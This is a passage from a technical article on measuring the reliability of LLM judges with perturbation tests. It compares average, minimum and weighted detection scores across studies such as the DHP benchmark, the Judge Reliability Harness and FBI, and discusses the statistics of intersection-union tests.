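DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest detection rate in every comparison. Its best result, 68.9%, comes from an audit of 250 MT-Bench conversations with five kinds of damage, in which it missed every format violation. If each kind of damage had the same number of cases, its average on the other four was about 86%. A developer who assumed that the judge misses about three in ten faults of every kind would greatly overestimate how well it detects format violations and, on the whole, underestimate how well it detects the other faults.

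Hassell and colleagues audit the whole setup, including the prompt and rubric, so a fault they find may lie outside the model. For example, a judge may ignore formatting because its rubric doesn't cover it. The developer can then fix the rubric instead of replacing the model, but the overall rate would not have shown that anything needed fixing.

In the same audit, the average for harmless edits was much closer to the worst result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict after 15.9% of the edits that only reordered the rubric, the worst type, compared with an overall rate of about 12%. The overall rate therefore describes the effect of harmless edits reasonably well, but a developer can only know that after looking at the results for each type.

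The rules for counting changes also favor the judge. In the demonstration, any drop in the score after a damaging edit counts as a detection, but a change of up to one point after a harmless edit counts as no change. Some of the detections may therefore be small random drops.

### How the damage was written

Switching the model that wrote the damaging edits changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average, but the change ranged from 0.8 points for Gemma 3 4B to 19 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both on GSM8K. For harmless edits, the same switch made an average difference of only 0.5 points.

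The three judges ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the damage, so comparisons within one audit are fairly reliable. Comparisons between audits are riskier. On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna detected 54.9% of Kimi K3's damage, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of Qwen's. Someone who took these numbers from separate reports would conclude that GPT-5.6 Luna was the better judge, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected more whenever both judged the same damage.

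Kimi K3's edits may have higher detection rates because its errors were more obvious, or because more of Qwen's edits did little real harm. The higher rates therefore do not show that Kimi K3's edits make a better test. Someone would have to read the altered texts to find out why the rates differ. Until then, a report of an average detection rate should name the model that made the edits.

Accuracy on unaltered examples can hide even more of a judge's failures than an average detection rate does. Gemma 3 4B judged more than 90% of the unaltered GSM8K solutions correctly but detected only about 10% of the perturbations.

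### A better average with a worse blind spot

Changing a judge can raise its average score while lowering its worst one. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with correct records of AI agents doing tasks such as looking up test results and ordering drugs in a simulated hospital records system. She made 416 copies, each with one error, and gave them to six judges with downloadable weights. The judges saw every action, the system's responses and the agent's reasoning. The table compares the six judges' average detection rate with the results of a majority vote among them and of the ordinary program the benchmark uses for grading.

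| Error | Cases | Six judges, average | Majority vote | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
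| Wrong medical code | 60 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 91% |

Majority voting raised the overall detection rate from 84% to 87% but lowered the rate for misreported values from 49% to 35%. Anyone choosing by the average would adopt voting despite this drop. A vote tends to strengthen whichever verdict is already more common, so when most judges miss an error, it overrules the few that catch it. The vote missed 18 of the errors that Ghafouri rated at the two highest of four harm levels, and all 18 were misreported values.

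Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that called a record safe, and in nine of them the judge's explanation included the fact that the reported value contradicted the hospital record. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found the same behavior in models that judge images and descriptions of images, which sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score. They tested four leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 kinds of damage. Even these models failed much more often in some categories, such as fine visual details and violations of physical laws, than in others, and in some cases they missed more than half of the damaged outputs.

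The benchmark's own grader catches 91% of errors overall, the highest rate in Ghafouri's table. It catches every error of seven types but accepts all 38 records in which the agent skipped a required lab check. Its lead depends on how many cases of each type the test contains. If each type counts equally, the majority vote leads, with 88.1% to the grader's 87.5%.

Averages can also make a useful tool look dispensable. Ghafouri tested a separate rule-based checker that detected only 71% of errors overall and missed every wrong medical code. The majority vote caught all the wrong codes, but the checker caught 70% of the misreported values, twice as many as the vote. Together they detected 97% of all errors.

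KC reports a small example of a judge that did better on average in one language than in another, but worse on one kind of error. BabelJudge tests whether a judge prefers an original answer to a copy with one of five kinds of damage: missing sentences, shuffled sentences, altered numbers, missing names, or padding made of repeated sentences. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was slightly more accurate overall in Hindi (83.5%) than in English (81.5%), but it chose the padded answer 25% of the time in Hindi and only 7.5% of the time in English.

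BabelJudge's overall reliability score penalizes a judge for preferring padded answers only when it chooses them more than half the time. Hindi therefore received no penalty and had the higher reliability score, 0.714 against 0.700. The difference in padding mistakes, 10 against 3, could be chance, because it comes from 40 verdicts per language on just ten original answers. But at any sample size, the formula ignores padding mistakes that occur in half the verdicts or fewer.

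A low average can hide a strength in the same way. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted 42 kinds of flaw in six British research proposals and their supporting documents, then checked whether an AI reviewer criticized them. The overall detection rate was 21.2%, but it was 41% for mismatches between a proposal and the aims of the funding program, and 70% for one kind of mismatch. The rate was 6% for unclear writing, and 0% when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms.

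The profile suggests using the reviewer to check whether a proposal fits the funding program, and having people judge clarity. The reviewer's ability to check fit needs further testing, because Thorne and colleagues created the mismatches by editing the program's description instead of the proposals. They suspect that the model had learned what such descriptions normally look like, which would make the changes easier to spot than a real mismatch in a new proposal.

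## What the minimum score shows, and how far to trust it

The minimum score is the lowest score in a judge's profile. For discernment scores, the formula is:

minimum D = min(D₁, D₂, …, D_P)

Judges A and B from the previous section have minimum scores of 0.4 and 2.0. Judge A's 13.0 on answers to a different question does not raise its minimum. Wang and colleagues report the minimum alongside the average because a judge with an acceptable average may still fail on certain kinds of damage.

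### What a passing minimum proves

A minimum above 1 means that D is above 1 on every error type. Researchers who run many tests usually require stronger evidence from each one, because every extra test is another chance for a lucky result. A minimum above 1 needs no such correction, because the judge must pass on all twelve types.

Berger (1980) explains why in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using upholstery fabric as an example. A 1978 industry standard lists nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, resistance to 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and colors that hold up in water and light. A buyer wants to accept a fabric only if it meets all nine. Berger's rule is to test each requirement separately at the 5% level and accept the fabric only if it passes every test.

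Suppose a fabric fades too quickly in light but is otherwise excellent. The buyer will accept it only if it passes the fading test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other eight tests can only lower that risk, since the fabric has to pass them too. The argument covers every bad fabric, because a bad fabric fails at least one requirement. It also holds whether or not the test results are related, so the rule suits the DHP benchmark, where all the perturbation types share the same 100 original texts.

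Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. In *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, Saikali and Berger (1998) credit Gleser (1973) and the 1982 version of Berger's paper with first describing it. They also state the question in terms of a minimum. A product is unacceptable if, after subtracting each standard from the product's corresponding true value, the smallest difference is zero or less.

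The p-value for the claim that a judge notices every kind of damage is therefore the largest p-value in its profile, and the minimum D is that p-value converted to the D scale. Judge B's minimum of 2.0 corresponds to p = 0.0025, and judge A's minimum of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.30. A passing average shows only that the judge notices at least one kind of damage.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the separate tests. If the benchmark's unweighted scores omit the factor M, a judge of summaries that ignored one kind of damage but did well on the rest would still get a passing minimum score about 20% of the time.

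The benchmark's standard is also low, since a judge can pass even if it reacts to only one damaged text in 20. A tester can apply Berger's rule to a stricter standard, such as detecting at least 80% of each kind of damage. With 100 texts per type, the judge would have to catch at least 87 of each type, because a judge with a true rate of 80% does that slightly less than 5% of the time. With ten texts per type, even a perfect result is not enough, because such a judge catches all ten 11% of the time.

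### The worst type and the worst version of each text

"Worst case" can also refer to single texts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, measures how well models cope with typos, odd capitalization and similar changes to a question. It takes the model's worst result across the altered versions of each question, then averages these results over all the questions. HELM tests models that answer questions, but the same calculation works for judges.

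In this invented example, a judge grades four texts, each damaged in three ways:

| Text | Typos | Invented names | Reordering | All three caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Caught | Missed | No |
| 2 | Caught | Missed | Caught | No |
| 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught | No |
| 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Yes |
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The judge's average detection rate and its rate for the worst type of damage are both 75%, but its score under HELM's method is 25%. That score can't exceed the rate for the worst type, because a text counts only if the judge catches every type of damage to it. The score equals that rate when all the misses fall on one type, and is furthest below it when the misses are spread evenly across types, as they are here.

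The minimum over types helps a developer find a weakness. The minimum over versions better reflects what happens when someone tries several faults in the same text until one gets past the judge. Both cover only the changes on the tester's list. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* notes that finding the worst possible change would take many queries, each adapted to the model's earlier answers, which was not feasible at that benchmark's scale.

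Worst-group accuracy is an older measure similar to the minimum score. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the bird to its habitat. A standard image model classified the birds with 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In recognizing hair color in photographs of celebrities, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

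Sagawa and colleagues then trained models to do well on the worst group instead of on average. Under the usual training settings, this did not help with the hair-color task, because the model could fit its training examples perfectly in every group and still fail on new ones. When they also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%, and average accuracy was 91.8%. A low minimum can therefore reflect a fault that developers can mostly fix without losing much accuracy elsewhere.

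Their mathematics also gives the minimum a practical meaning, because the model's worst result over all possible mixes of the groups is its result on the worst group alone. By the same reasoning, a judge that detects 90% of typos and 30% of invented names will catch at least 30% of the errors in any mix of the two, as long as the errors resemble those in the test. A user who doesn't know the mix can rely on that figure, but it will be too low unless nearly all the errors are invented names. The guarantee applies to detection rates, not to D.

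A tester can also take the worst result within each group of related changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did this for harmless changes to test questions and averaged the results over six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 percentage points to the worst word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, but only 0.38 points to the worst paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.61 points to the worst padding (extra characters at the start or end of the question) and nothing to paraphrases. A single minimum across all the changes would not have shown how well both models handled paraphrases.

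### The minimums in the DHP benchmark

Far fewer judges pass when judged by their minimum score than by their average. Wang and colleagues found that on SumPubMed, a dataset of scientific articles, every model they tested except GPT4-Turbo had a minimum below 1, with or without expert weights. Because the articles are long, they tested only models that could process at least 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on this dataset.

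Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters had much lower minimums than larger ones, especially on summaries and translations. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B had good averages for small models, but their minimums on summaries were very low. Vicuna1.5-13B and Llama3-70B, which Wang and colleagues recommend, had minimums above 1 on most tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the SumPubMed results to complex scientific terminology, which makes subtle errors hard to spot without background knowledge. The errors were also sparser in the scientific summaries, which average 115 words, about twice as many as the news summaries. The minor version of the invented-name edit replaces only one name in a summary of either kind, and minor deletions remove one character in 40 from the scientific summaries and one in 34 from the news summaries. A model could therefore score lower on SumPubMed even if it understood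 the science.

The published results give each model's average and minimum scores without identifying which type of error produced the minimum, so we can't tell from them whether the cause is a lack of scientific knowledge, as Wang and colleagues propose. That explanation is plausible if the minimum came from invented names, but less likely if it came from typos or shuffled sentences.

The later version of the benchmark, which Wang and colleagues used to test 19 models, may also use different edits. The paper's abstract lists "factual inconsistencies" as sentence-level damage, a label not in the original list of edits. The abstract gives no minimum scores. The results above describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to judges in use in 2026.

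### The minimums in the Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, provides more recent minimums from tests of four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, Persuade consists of student essays that the judge grades from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful requests.

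On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the "label flip" test is like those in the DHP benchmark. A model rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. The other seven tests check whether the judge's verdict stays the same: three change the layout, one paraphrases the response, one lengthens it, one shortens it, and one has the judge grade duplicates of it. Instead of a label flip, Persuade uses new essays that a model writes, meant to deserve each of the six grades.

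Each score is the percentage of items on which the judge gave the expected verdict. These are the results over the eight tests:

| Benchmark | Judge | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | Llama 4 Maverick | 78.75% | 50% |
| FORTRESS | GPT-4o | 70.00% | 50% |
| FORTRESS | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.42% | 60% |
| FORTRESS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.46% | 30% |
| HarmBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 73.92% | 38% |
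| HarmBench | GPT-4o | 62.33% | 40% |
| HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.33% | 40% |
| HarmBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.50% | 40% |
| Persuade | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.20% | 40% |
| Persuade | Llama 4 Maverick | 52.62% | 30% |
| Persuade | GPT-4o | 48.43% | 30% |
| Persuade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.26% | 20% |

On FORTRESS, Llama 4 Maverick has the best mean, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best minimum and ranks third on the mean. On HarmBench, Llama 4 Maverick has the best mean and the lowest minimum. On Persuade, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best mean and the best minimum.

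The tests mix damaging and harmless edits, so the minimums do not all reflect the same kind of fault. Dev and colleagues also published the range and spread of scores for each test, which is enough to work out which tests produced several of the minimums. On FORTRESS, the label-flip scores must have been 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% for both GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four minimums therefore come from the label-flip test, the only one that uses damaging edits. Dev and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick as the judge that tends to be most reliable, but it recognized only half of the reversed responses.

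On HarmBench, Llama 4 Maverick's minimum of 38% comes from grading duplicates, and the other three judges' minimums of 40% come from changes in layout. All four judges scored at least 53% on the label flip. Unlike the minimums in the DHP benchmark, these don't measure missed damage.

The Persuade scores are also hard to interpret because a judge must give exactly the expected grade, so an error of one point counts as much as an error of five. On average, the judges matched the expected grade for 42.5% of the essays with altered layouts but only 37.5% of the unaltered duplicates. The low scores may therefore reflect disagreement about what the essays deserve more than sensitivity to layout. To separate the two, a tester could compare each judge's grade for an altered essay with its grade for the original.

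For AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 and used only two tests, one with planted violations and one with transcripts corrected to satisfy the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged 81.25%, with minimums of 68.75% and 75%, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5's minimum came from the planted violations, where it missed five of 16, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from the corrected transcripts, where it wrongly rejected four of 16. A buyer would need separate minimums for damaging and harmless edits to see this difference.

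### How chance lowers the minimum

Most of these comparisons depend on very few items. Each FORTRESS test except repeated grading uses ten responses, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead on the minimum, 60% to 50%, is one response. Its lead over Llama 4 Maverick on the label flip is two responses. Even if the two judges differed only on those two responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a one in four chance of getting both right if the judges were equally good.

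The number of items also seems to vary between tests. Dev and colleagues say they selected ten HarmBench responses, but ten items can't produce scores such as 53.33% and 93.33%, while 15 could. On Persuade, the scores for the newly written essays are fractions with a denominator of 31. The repeated-grading test produces more verdicts, but they all cover the same few responses, so they are less informative than the same number of verdicts on different responses.

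Small tests make any score imprecise, and they also bias the minimum downward. A judge's average can be too high or too low by luck, but errors on individual tests tend to cancel out. The lowest score tends to come from a test where the judge was weak, unlucky or both, so it is usually too low. The table shows the average lowest score for a judge whose true rate is 80% on every test, assuming the tests are independent.

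| Number of tests | 10 items per test | 100 items per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 67% | 76% |
| 8 | 61% | 74% |
| 16 | 56% | 73% |
| 40 | 50% | 71% |

With eight tests of ten items each, this judge's lowest score will typically be about 60%, which looks like a weak spot even though the judge has none. The effect is usually smaller if the tests share the same original texts.

The FORTRESS minimums look much less alarming once chance is taken into account. A judge with a true rate of 70% on all eight tests would have an average minimum of 49%, almost exactly the minimum of GPT-4o, whose mean was 70%. The same judge would have a minimum of 60% or more about 27% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is not remarkable either. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's minimum of 30% is weak evidence that its true rate differs between tests, because a judge with a true rate of 63% on all eight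 would score 30% or lower on at least one of them about one time in four.

Testing more types of error lowers the minimum score at any test size, so in the DHP benchmark the minimum across six types for stories is not comparable with the minimum across twelve for news summaries. If all the scores had the same true value and varied independently with a standard deviation of about 0.6, the lowest of six would be 0.76 below that value on average, and the lowest of twelve would be 0.98 below it. This difference could account for a small part of the models' better results on stories.

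The simplest remedy is to test more items. With eight tests of 400 items each, the average minimum for the judge with a true rate of 80% is about 77%. If that is too expensive, testers can at least report an interval for the true minimum.

Such an interval needs a different calculation at each end. The tester finds the lower end by calculating an ordinary lower confidence limit for each type and taking the lowest. This needs no correction for the number of types, for the same reason that Berger's rule needs none. The lowest limit is never higher than the limit for the truly worst type, so it is at least as cautious. The upper end is the lowest of the upper limits, but an unluckily low limit on any type could put it below the true minimum, so each limit must be stricter.

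Suppose a judge's lowest score over eight types of damage is 60%. With ten texts per type, the 95% interval for its true minimum runs from 26% to 93%, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 texts per type, the interval runs from 50% to 73%, so a tester could be fairly sure that the judge misses more than a quarter of at least one type of damage.

Another remedy is to test the worst type again on fresh texts. Its original score was the lowest partly because of bad luck, which is unlikely to recur. For a judge with a true rate of 80% on every type, the type that scored 61% would score 80% on average in the retest. If the new score is also low, the weakness is probably real. Retesting one type out of eight takes about an eighth as much work as repeating the whole audit, so the tester can use many more texts for it. The tester should report the second score separately, because averaging it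 with the first would bring back some of the bad luck.

A minimum is easier to trust when it is far below all the other scores. The grader in Ghafouri's study scored 0% on skipped lab checks but caught every other error, and chance cannot plausibly explain that 0%. The bias in the minimum is greatest when all the true rates are close together, which is also when it matters least which error type is worst.

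### How long lists fail good judges

The intersection-union test guards against accepting a bad judge, but it can easily reject a good one. If a judge has a 90% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, it has only a 28% chance of passing all of them (0.9¹²). To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.1% chance on each test. The chance of passing all twelve is higher when the tests are related, and would be 90% if the judge always passed or failed them together.

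Saikali and Berger acknowledge that tests built this way often have poor power, meaning they often fail to recognize a product that meets every standard. They propose more powerful versions, but these would be awkward to use on judges. One accepts a product with p-values of 0.07 and 0.07 on two standards but rejects one with 0.07 and 0.03, so better evidence on one standard can turn a pass into a fail. Their proofs also assume independent samples, but different types of perturbation are usually applied to the same original texts. Berger shows that, under certain conditions, the simple rule is the most powerful of the methods in which better results can never turn a pass into a fail.

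A minimum below 1 is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot. It means that for at least one type of error, the test did not produce convincing evidence that the judge detected the damage. The judge may have missed it, or the test may have been too small. A real weakness is more likely for the smaller models in the DHP benchmark, whose minimums were very low on some tasks, than for a judge with a minimum of 0.9.

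Testing more texts helps here too. Suppose a judge lowers its grade for 65% of the damaged texts of each type and raises it for the other 35%, always by the same amount. With 100 texts, it passes the test for any one type about 91% of the time, but if the tests are independent, it passes all twelve only 33% of the time. With 200 texts, that rises to 96%.

But more texts also raise D for judges that barely detect the damage, so a fixed standard is safer. One such standard requires a judge to detect at least 80% of every type, with the pass mark set so that a judge whose true rate is 80% or less on even one type has at most a 5% chance of passing. With 100 texts per type, a judge must catch 87 of each type, and one whose true rate is 90% on each of eight types will pass only about 35% of the time. With 400 texts per type, the pass mark is 334, and the same judge will almost always pass.

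### When the edit does no harm

A judge can also have a low minimum score because a test is faulty. Suppose a summary about a bridge closure ends "Buses will use Park Road. Cyclists can use the footbridge." Swapping these sentences does no harm, so a judge is right to give both versions the same grade. Some summaries with minor reordering in the DHP benchmark may also be as good as the originals.

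Some edited texts may even be identical to the originals, because a program that shuffles two sentences at random will leave them in their original order half the time. Wang and colleagues describe the edit as a random shuffle and do not mention a safeguard against this, though their program may have had one.

Harmless edits distort the minimum much more than the average, and the more of them a type of perturbation contains, the more likely that type is to supply the minimum. Suppose a judge catches every real fault in twelve types of perturbation, but 40% of the edits of one type are harmless. Leaving aside grades that fall by chance, the judge's average detection rate will still be about 97%, but its minimum will be about 60%, and a reader will wrongly conclude that it has a serious weakness.

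If every judge scores badly on the same type of error, testers should suspect the edits or the expected verdicts before concluding that the judges are weak. On Persuade, all four judges scored exactly 40% on one of the layout tests. They come from different companies, so a problem with the essays or their expected grades is at least as likely as a shared weakness. On SumPubMed, GPT4-Turbo's minimum score was a pass, which suggests that every type of error included at least some damage that a judge could notice.

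An automatic check catches only some bad edits. Dev and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that each edited text had the intended effect, then had a person review the results. The reviewer accepted all the FORTRESS, HarmBench and Persuade edits as they were, but changed one or more messages in 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts with planted violations. Dev and colleagues say this was mainly because safety training made GPT-4o, which wrote those edits, reluctant to produce harmful behavior. Without the human review, some judges would probably have lost points for accepting transcripts that contained no real violation.

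Romanou and colleagues offer a model for checking edits on a larger scale, although their aim was to confirm that the edits were harmless. An LLM judge examined 100 examples of every kind of edit on every benchmark. For the riskiest kinds, such as deleting or merging words, three experts also labeled 35 examples per benchmark, to measure how well they agreed with each other and with the LLM judge. In 99.8% of cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

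To check damaging edits, checkers can compare the original and the altered copy, unlabeled and in random order, and say which is worse. If they often cannot tell, the tester should drop that type of edit or make the damage more severe. A sample of 35 edits is enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small one. Even if the checkers find real damage in all 35, up to about 8% of the remaining edits could be harmless.

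Checking every edit would take a lot of work, and it is not always necessary for the minimum. A tester can start with the error type on which the judge scored lowest and read the altered texts it failed to mark down. If most of them contain a real fault, the low score stands. If many do not, the tester should remove the harmless edits for every judge in the comparison and recalculate all the minimums. The new lowest score may belong to another error type, whose edits then need the same check. The tester should also read some of the edits the judge did mark down, because it may have lowered those grades by chance. Checking only the misses would make every judge look better than it is.

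## Giving character, word and sentence errors equal weight

A plain average counts every perturbation type once, so the weight of each kind of error depends on how many types the testers divide it into. Suppose a judge scores 4 on typos, 1 on invented names and 1 on shuffled sentences, which averages 2.0. If the testers split the typo test into three, for swapped, missing and doubled letters, and the judge scores 4 on each, its average rises to 2.8. The judge is no better, but typos now carry three-fifths of the weight instead of a third.

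A list of tests tends to fill up with typos, even if nobody intends it, because a short program can produce many kinds of them, while a subtle factual error takes a person or a capable model to write.

People who build economic indexes have the same problem, because equal weighting is still a choice of weights. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many statistics about a country into one number, weighting every statistic equally gives more weight to whichever group contains the most statistics.

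### The rule in the DHP benchmark

Wang and colleagues give each perturbation level the same total weight and share it equally among the types at that level. With three levels, the formula is:

level-balanced average = (mean D for character types + mean D for word types + mean D for sentence types) / 3

Each type therefore has a weight of 1/(L × n), where L is the number of levels and n is the number of types at its level. In the example above, the character mean stays at 4 no matter how many typo tests there are, so the average stays at 2.0.

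Wang and colleagues justify the rule only by saying that each level should contribute equally to the final score. They do not argue that errors at the three levels are equally common or equally serious.

The rule changes the weights in only two of the benchmark's four tasks:

| Task | Character types | Word types | Sentence types | Weight per type, plain | Weight per type, level-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
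| Summarization | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Story completion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Question answering | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/12 for character and word, 1/3 for sentence |
| Translation | 4 | 6 | None | 1/10 | 1/8 for character, 1/12 for word |

In these counts, the minor and major versions of an edit are separate types. Wang and colleagues mark which edits come in two versions, but do not explicitly say that each version has its own score. If the two versions share a score, the counts become 2, 2 and 2 for summaries, 2, 2 and 1 for question answering, and 2 and 3 for translation. The rule still makes no difference to summaries and stories, and still shifts weight in the same direction in the other two tasks.

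Equal weighting has a small effect in translation. The weight on character errors rises from 40% to 50%, so the average score of a judge that averages 5 on character errors and 3 on word errors rises from 3.8 to 4.0.

The lack of sentence-level tests for translation matters more. Wang and colleagues treat sentence-level damage as optional for very short texts, but their translations from German are about as long as the news summaries, which do have sentence-level tests. The translations average 437 characters and 3.8 sentences, and the summaries average 340 characters and 4.0 sentences. A single sentence-level test for translation would have received a third of the weight.

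In question answering, the only sentence-level test replaces the correct answer with the answer to a different question. This is presumably the easiest test, and giving the three error levels equal weight triples its weight from 1/9 to 1/3. A score of 3 on it is then enough to bring the average to 1, even if the other eight scores are all 0, whereas a plain average would require a score of 9. By an exact calculation, a judge scores 3 if it marks down 13 of the 100 wrong answers and leaves its other 87 grades unchanged.

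The heavy weight also makes the average more variable. If all nine scores vary independently by the same amount, the level-balanced average varies as much as a plain average of six such scores.

Wang and colleagues mention that Qwen1.5-72B gave variable results on question answering, and take this as a sign that larger models are not always better judges. One test supplies a third of the weight, so it alone might explain the result, but the published scores are not detailed enough to check.

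### A reversed ranking

Judges A and B, the two imaginary judges from the section on averages, show how much the rule can matter. B scores higher on eight of the nine error types, and A scores higher only on the type where the response answers a different question.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Character types, mean | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Word types, mean | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Sentence type | 13.0 | 7.0 |
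| Plain average | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Level-balanced average | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Level-balanced average, no score above 3 | 2.42 | 2.92 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Giving each level equal weight puts A ahead of B, even though A fails on two kinds of error and B passes on all of them. The one sentence-level test contributes 4.33 of A's 6.00 points, or 72%. Levels with equal weights still contribute unequally when the scores at one level are several times as high as the rest.

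A scores higher than B whenever the sentence-level test has more than 20% of the weight. A plain average over nine types gives that test 11%, and the level-balanced average gives it 33%. If the testers averaged the minor and major versions of each edit before taking a plain average, the sentence-level test would be one of five types and have exactly 20% of the weight, so both judges would score 4.60. The level-balanced averages would still be 6.00 and 5.00. An advantage of level balancing is that the result does not depend on whether the testers count two degrees of damage as one type or two.

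The reversal also depends on D having no upper limit. A tester might decide that a D of 3 (p = 0.000125) is convincing enough and count every higher score as 3. Judge B then leads by 2.92 to 2.42 with the same level weights. Any limit below 10 puts B ahead. Detection rates don't need a limit like this because they can't exceed 100%.

Weights have no effect on the minimum, so judge B stays ahead on that measure.

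### Duplicate tests

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) discuss the general problem of tests that look different but measure the same skill. They propose that adding a redundant copy of a test should not change the result, a requirement that a plain average does not meet.

Under the DHP rule, adding typo tests doesn't reduce the weight of the word or sentence level, but it does reduce the weight of other character-level tests. In question answering, deletions and typos each have a sixth of the total weight. Adding four more typo tests would raise typos to a quarter and lower deletions to a twelfth.

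Balduzzi and colleagues' own solution, Nash averaging, treats the evaluation as a game. One player picks a system and wants a high score, while the other picks a test and wants a low one. The second player's best strategy sets the tests' weights. If several strategies are equally good, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly, so a test and its copy share the weight that the test alone would have had.

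For judges A and B, Nash averaging would put all the weight on minor invented names, the kind of error on which both score lowest. Their Nash averages would be 0.4 and 2.0, the same as their minimums.

This example also illustrates two objections in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). The result may depend on only a few tests, even when plenty of data is available. Users also cannot give some tests more weight than others if the method ignores copies. For example, a publisher who cares mostly about grammar could not make it count more by adding grammar tests.

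It can also be hard to tell whether two tests are duplicates. The OECD gives an example from an index of how ready countries are for online business. In 2003, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88. Both might measure the same thing, or they might reflect different steps in adopting technology and each deserve full weight. The OECD recommends looking at what the measures mean as well as how closely they correlate. Similarly, even if judges that do well on deletions also do well on typos, both tests may still be needed.

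### Weights by item, category and ability

FBI, the 2024 benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues, groups errors by the ability they affect instead of by the size of the edit. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then inserted errors into its answers. Graduate students checked the altered answers and accepted only those that deserved a lower grade. The benchmark contains 1,884 of these answers in 22 categories, with 49 to 149 in each, and 516 answers with harmless changes.

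Doddapaneni and colleagues published the number of errors detected in each category, so readers can compare different weightings of the same verdicts. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's detection rates when it gave only a score and when it also explained its score.

| | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 27.7% | 42.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 32.9% | 45.5% |
| Instruction following | 29.0% | 42.5% |
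| Reasoning | 77.5% | 72.9% |
| Average, every item equal | 42.4% | 51.3% |
| Average, every category equal | 40.5% | 50.2% |
| Average, every ability equal | 41.8% | 50.9% |

The choice of weights changes each average by less than two points. The groups are fairly similar in size, and the larger ones are not consistently easier or harder. Explanations raise the average under all three schemes, and would lower it only if reasoning had at least about three-quarters of the weight.

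However, none of the three averages shows how much detection varied between categories. With scores only, GPT-4-Turbo detected 86% of coherence errors and 86% of wrong units, but 11% of spelling errors, 6% of removed facts and 5% of unjustified assumptions. The averages also exclude the harmless changes, on which explanations made the judge worse. It changed its score after 17% of them without explanations and 29% with them.

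These results are useful as an example of weighting but say little about judges in 2026, since GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023.

### When grouping changes the result

The choice of weights affects the average more when the groups of tests differ in both size and difficulty. Three of the eight FORTRESS tests by Dev and colleagues change only the layout of a response, so an unweighted average over the tests gives layout three times as much weight as the label flip, which is a single test.

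Grouping the eight tests into five families (layout, length, paraphrase, repeated grading and label flip) lowers the four judges' average from 70.4% to 67.6%. This gives less weight to layout, where the judges averaged 78.3%, and more to the label flip, where they averaged only 50%. On the student essays in Persuade, a similar regrouping raises the average from 47.9% to 50.6% because the layout tests there were harder than most.

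A tester could also use just two groups, one for the label flip and one for the seven tests in which the verdict should stay the same. On FORTRESS, this lowers the overall average to 61.7% and changes which judge comes first:

| Judge | Eight tests, equal weight | Label flip has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 69.7% |
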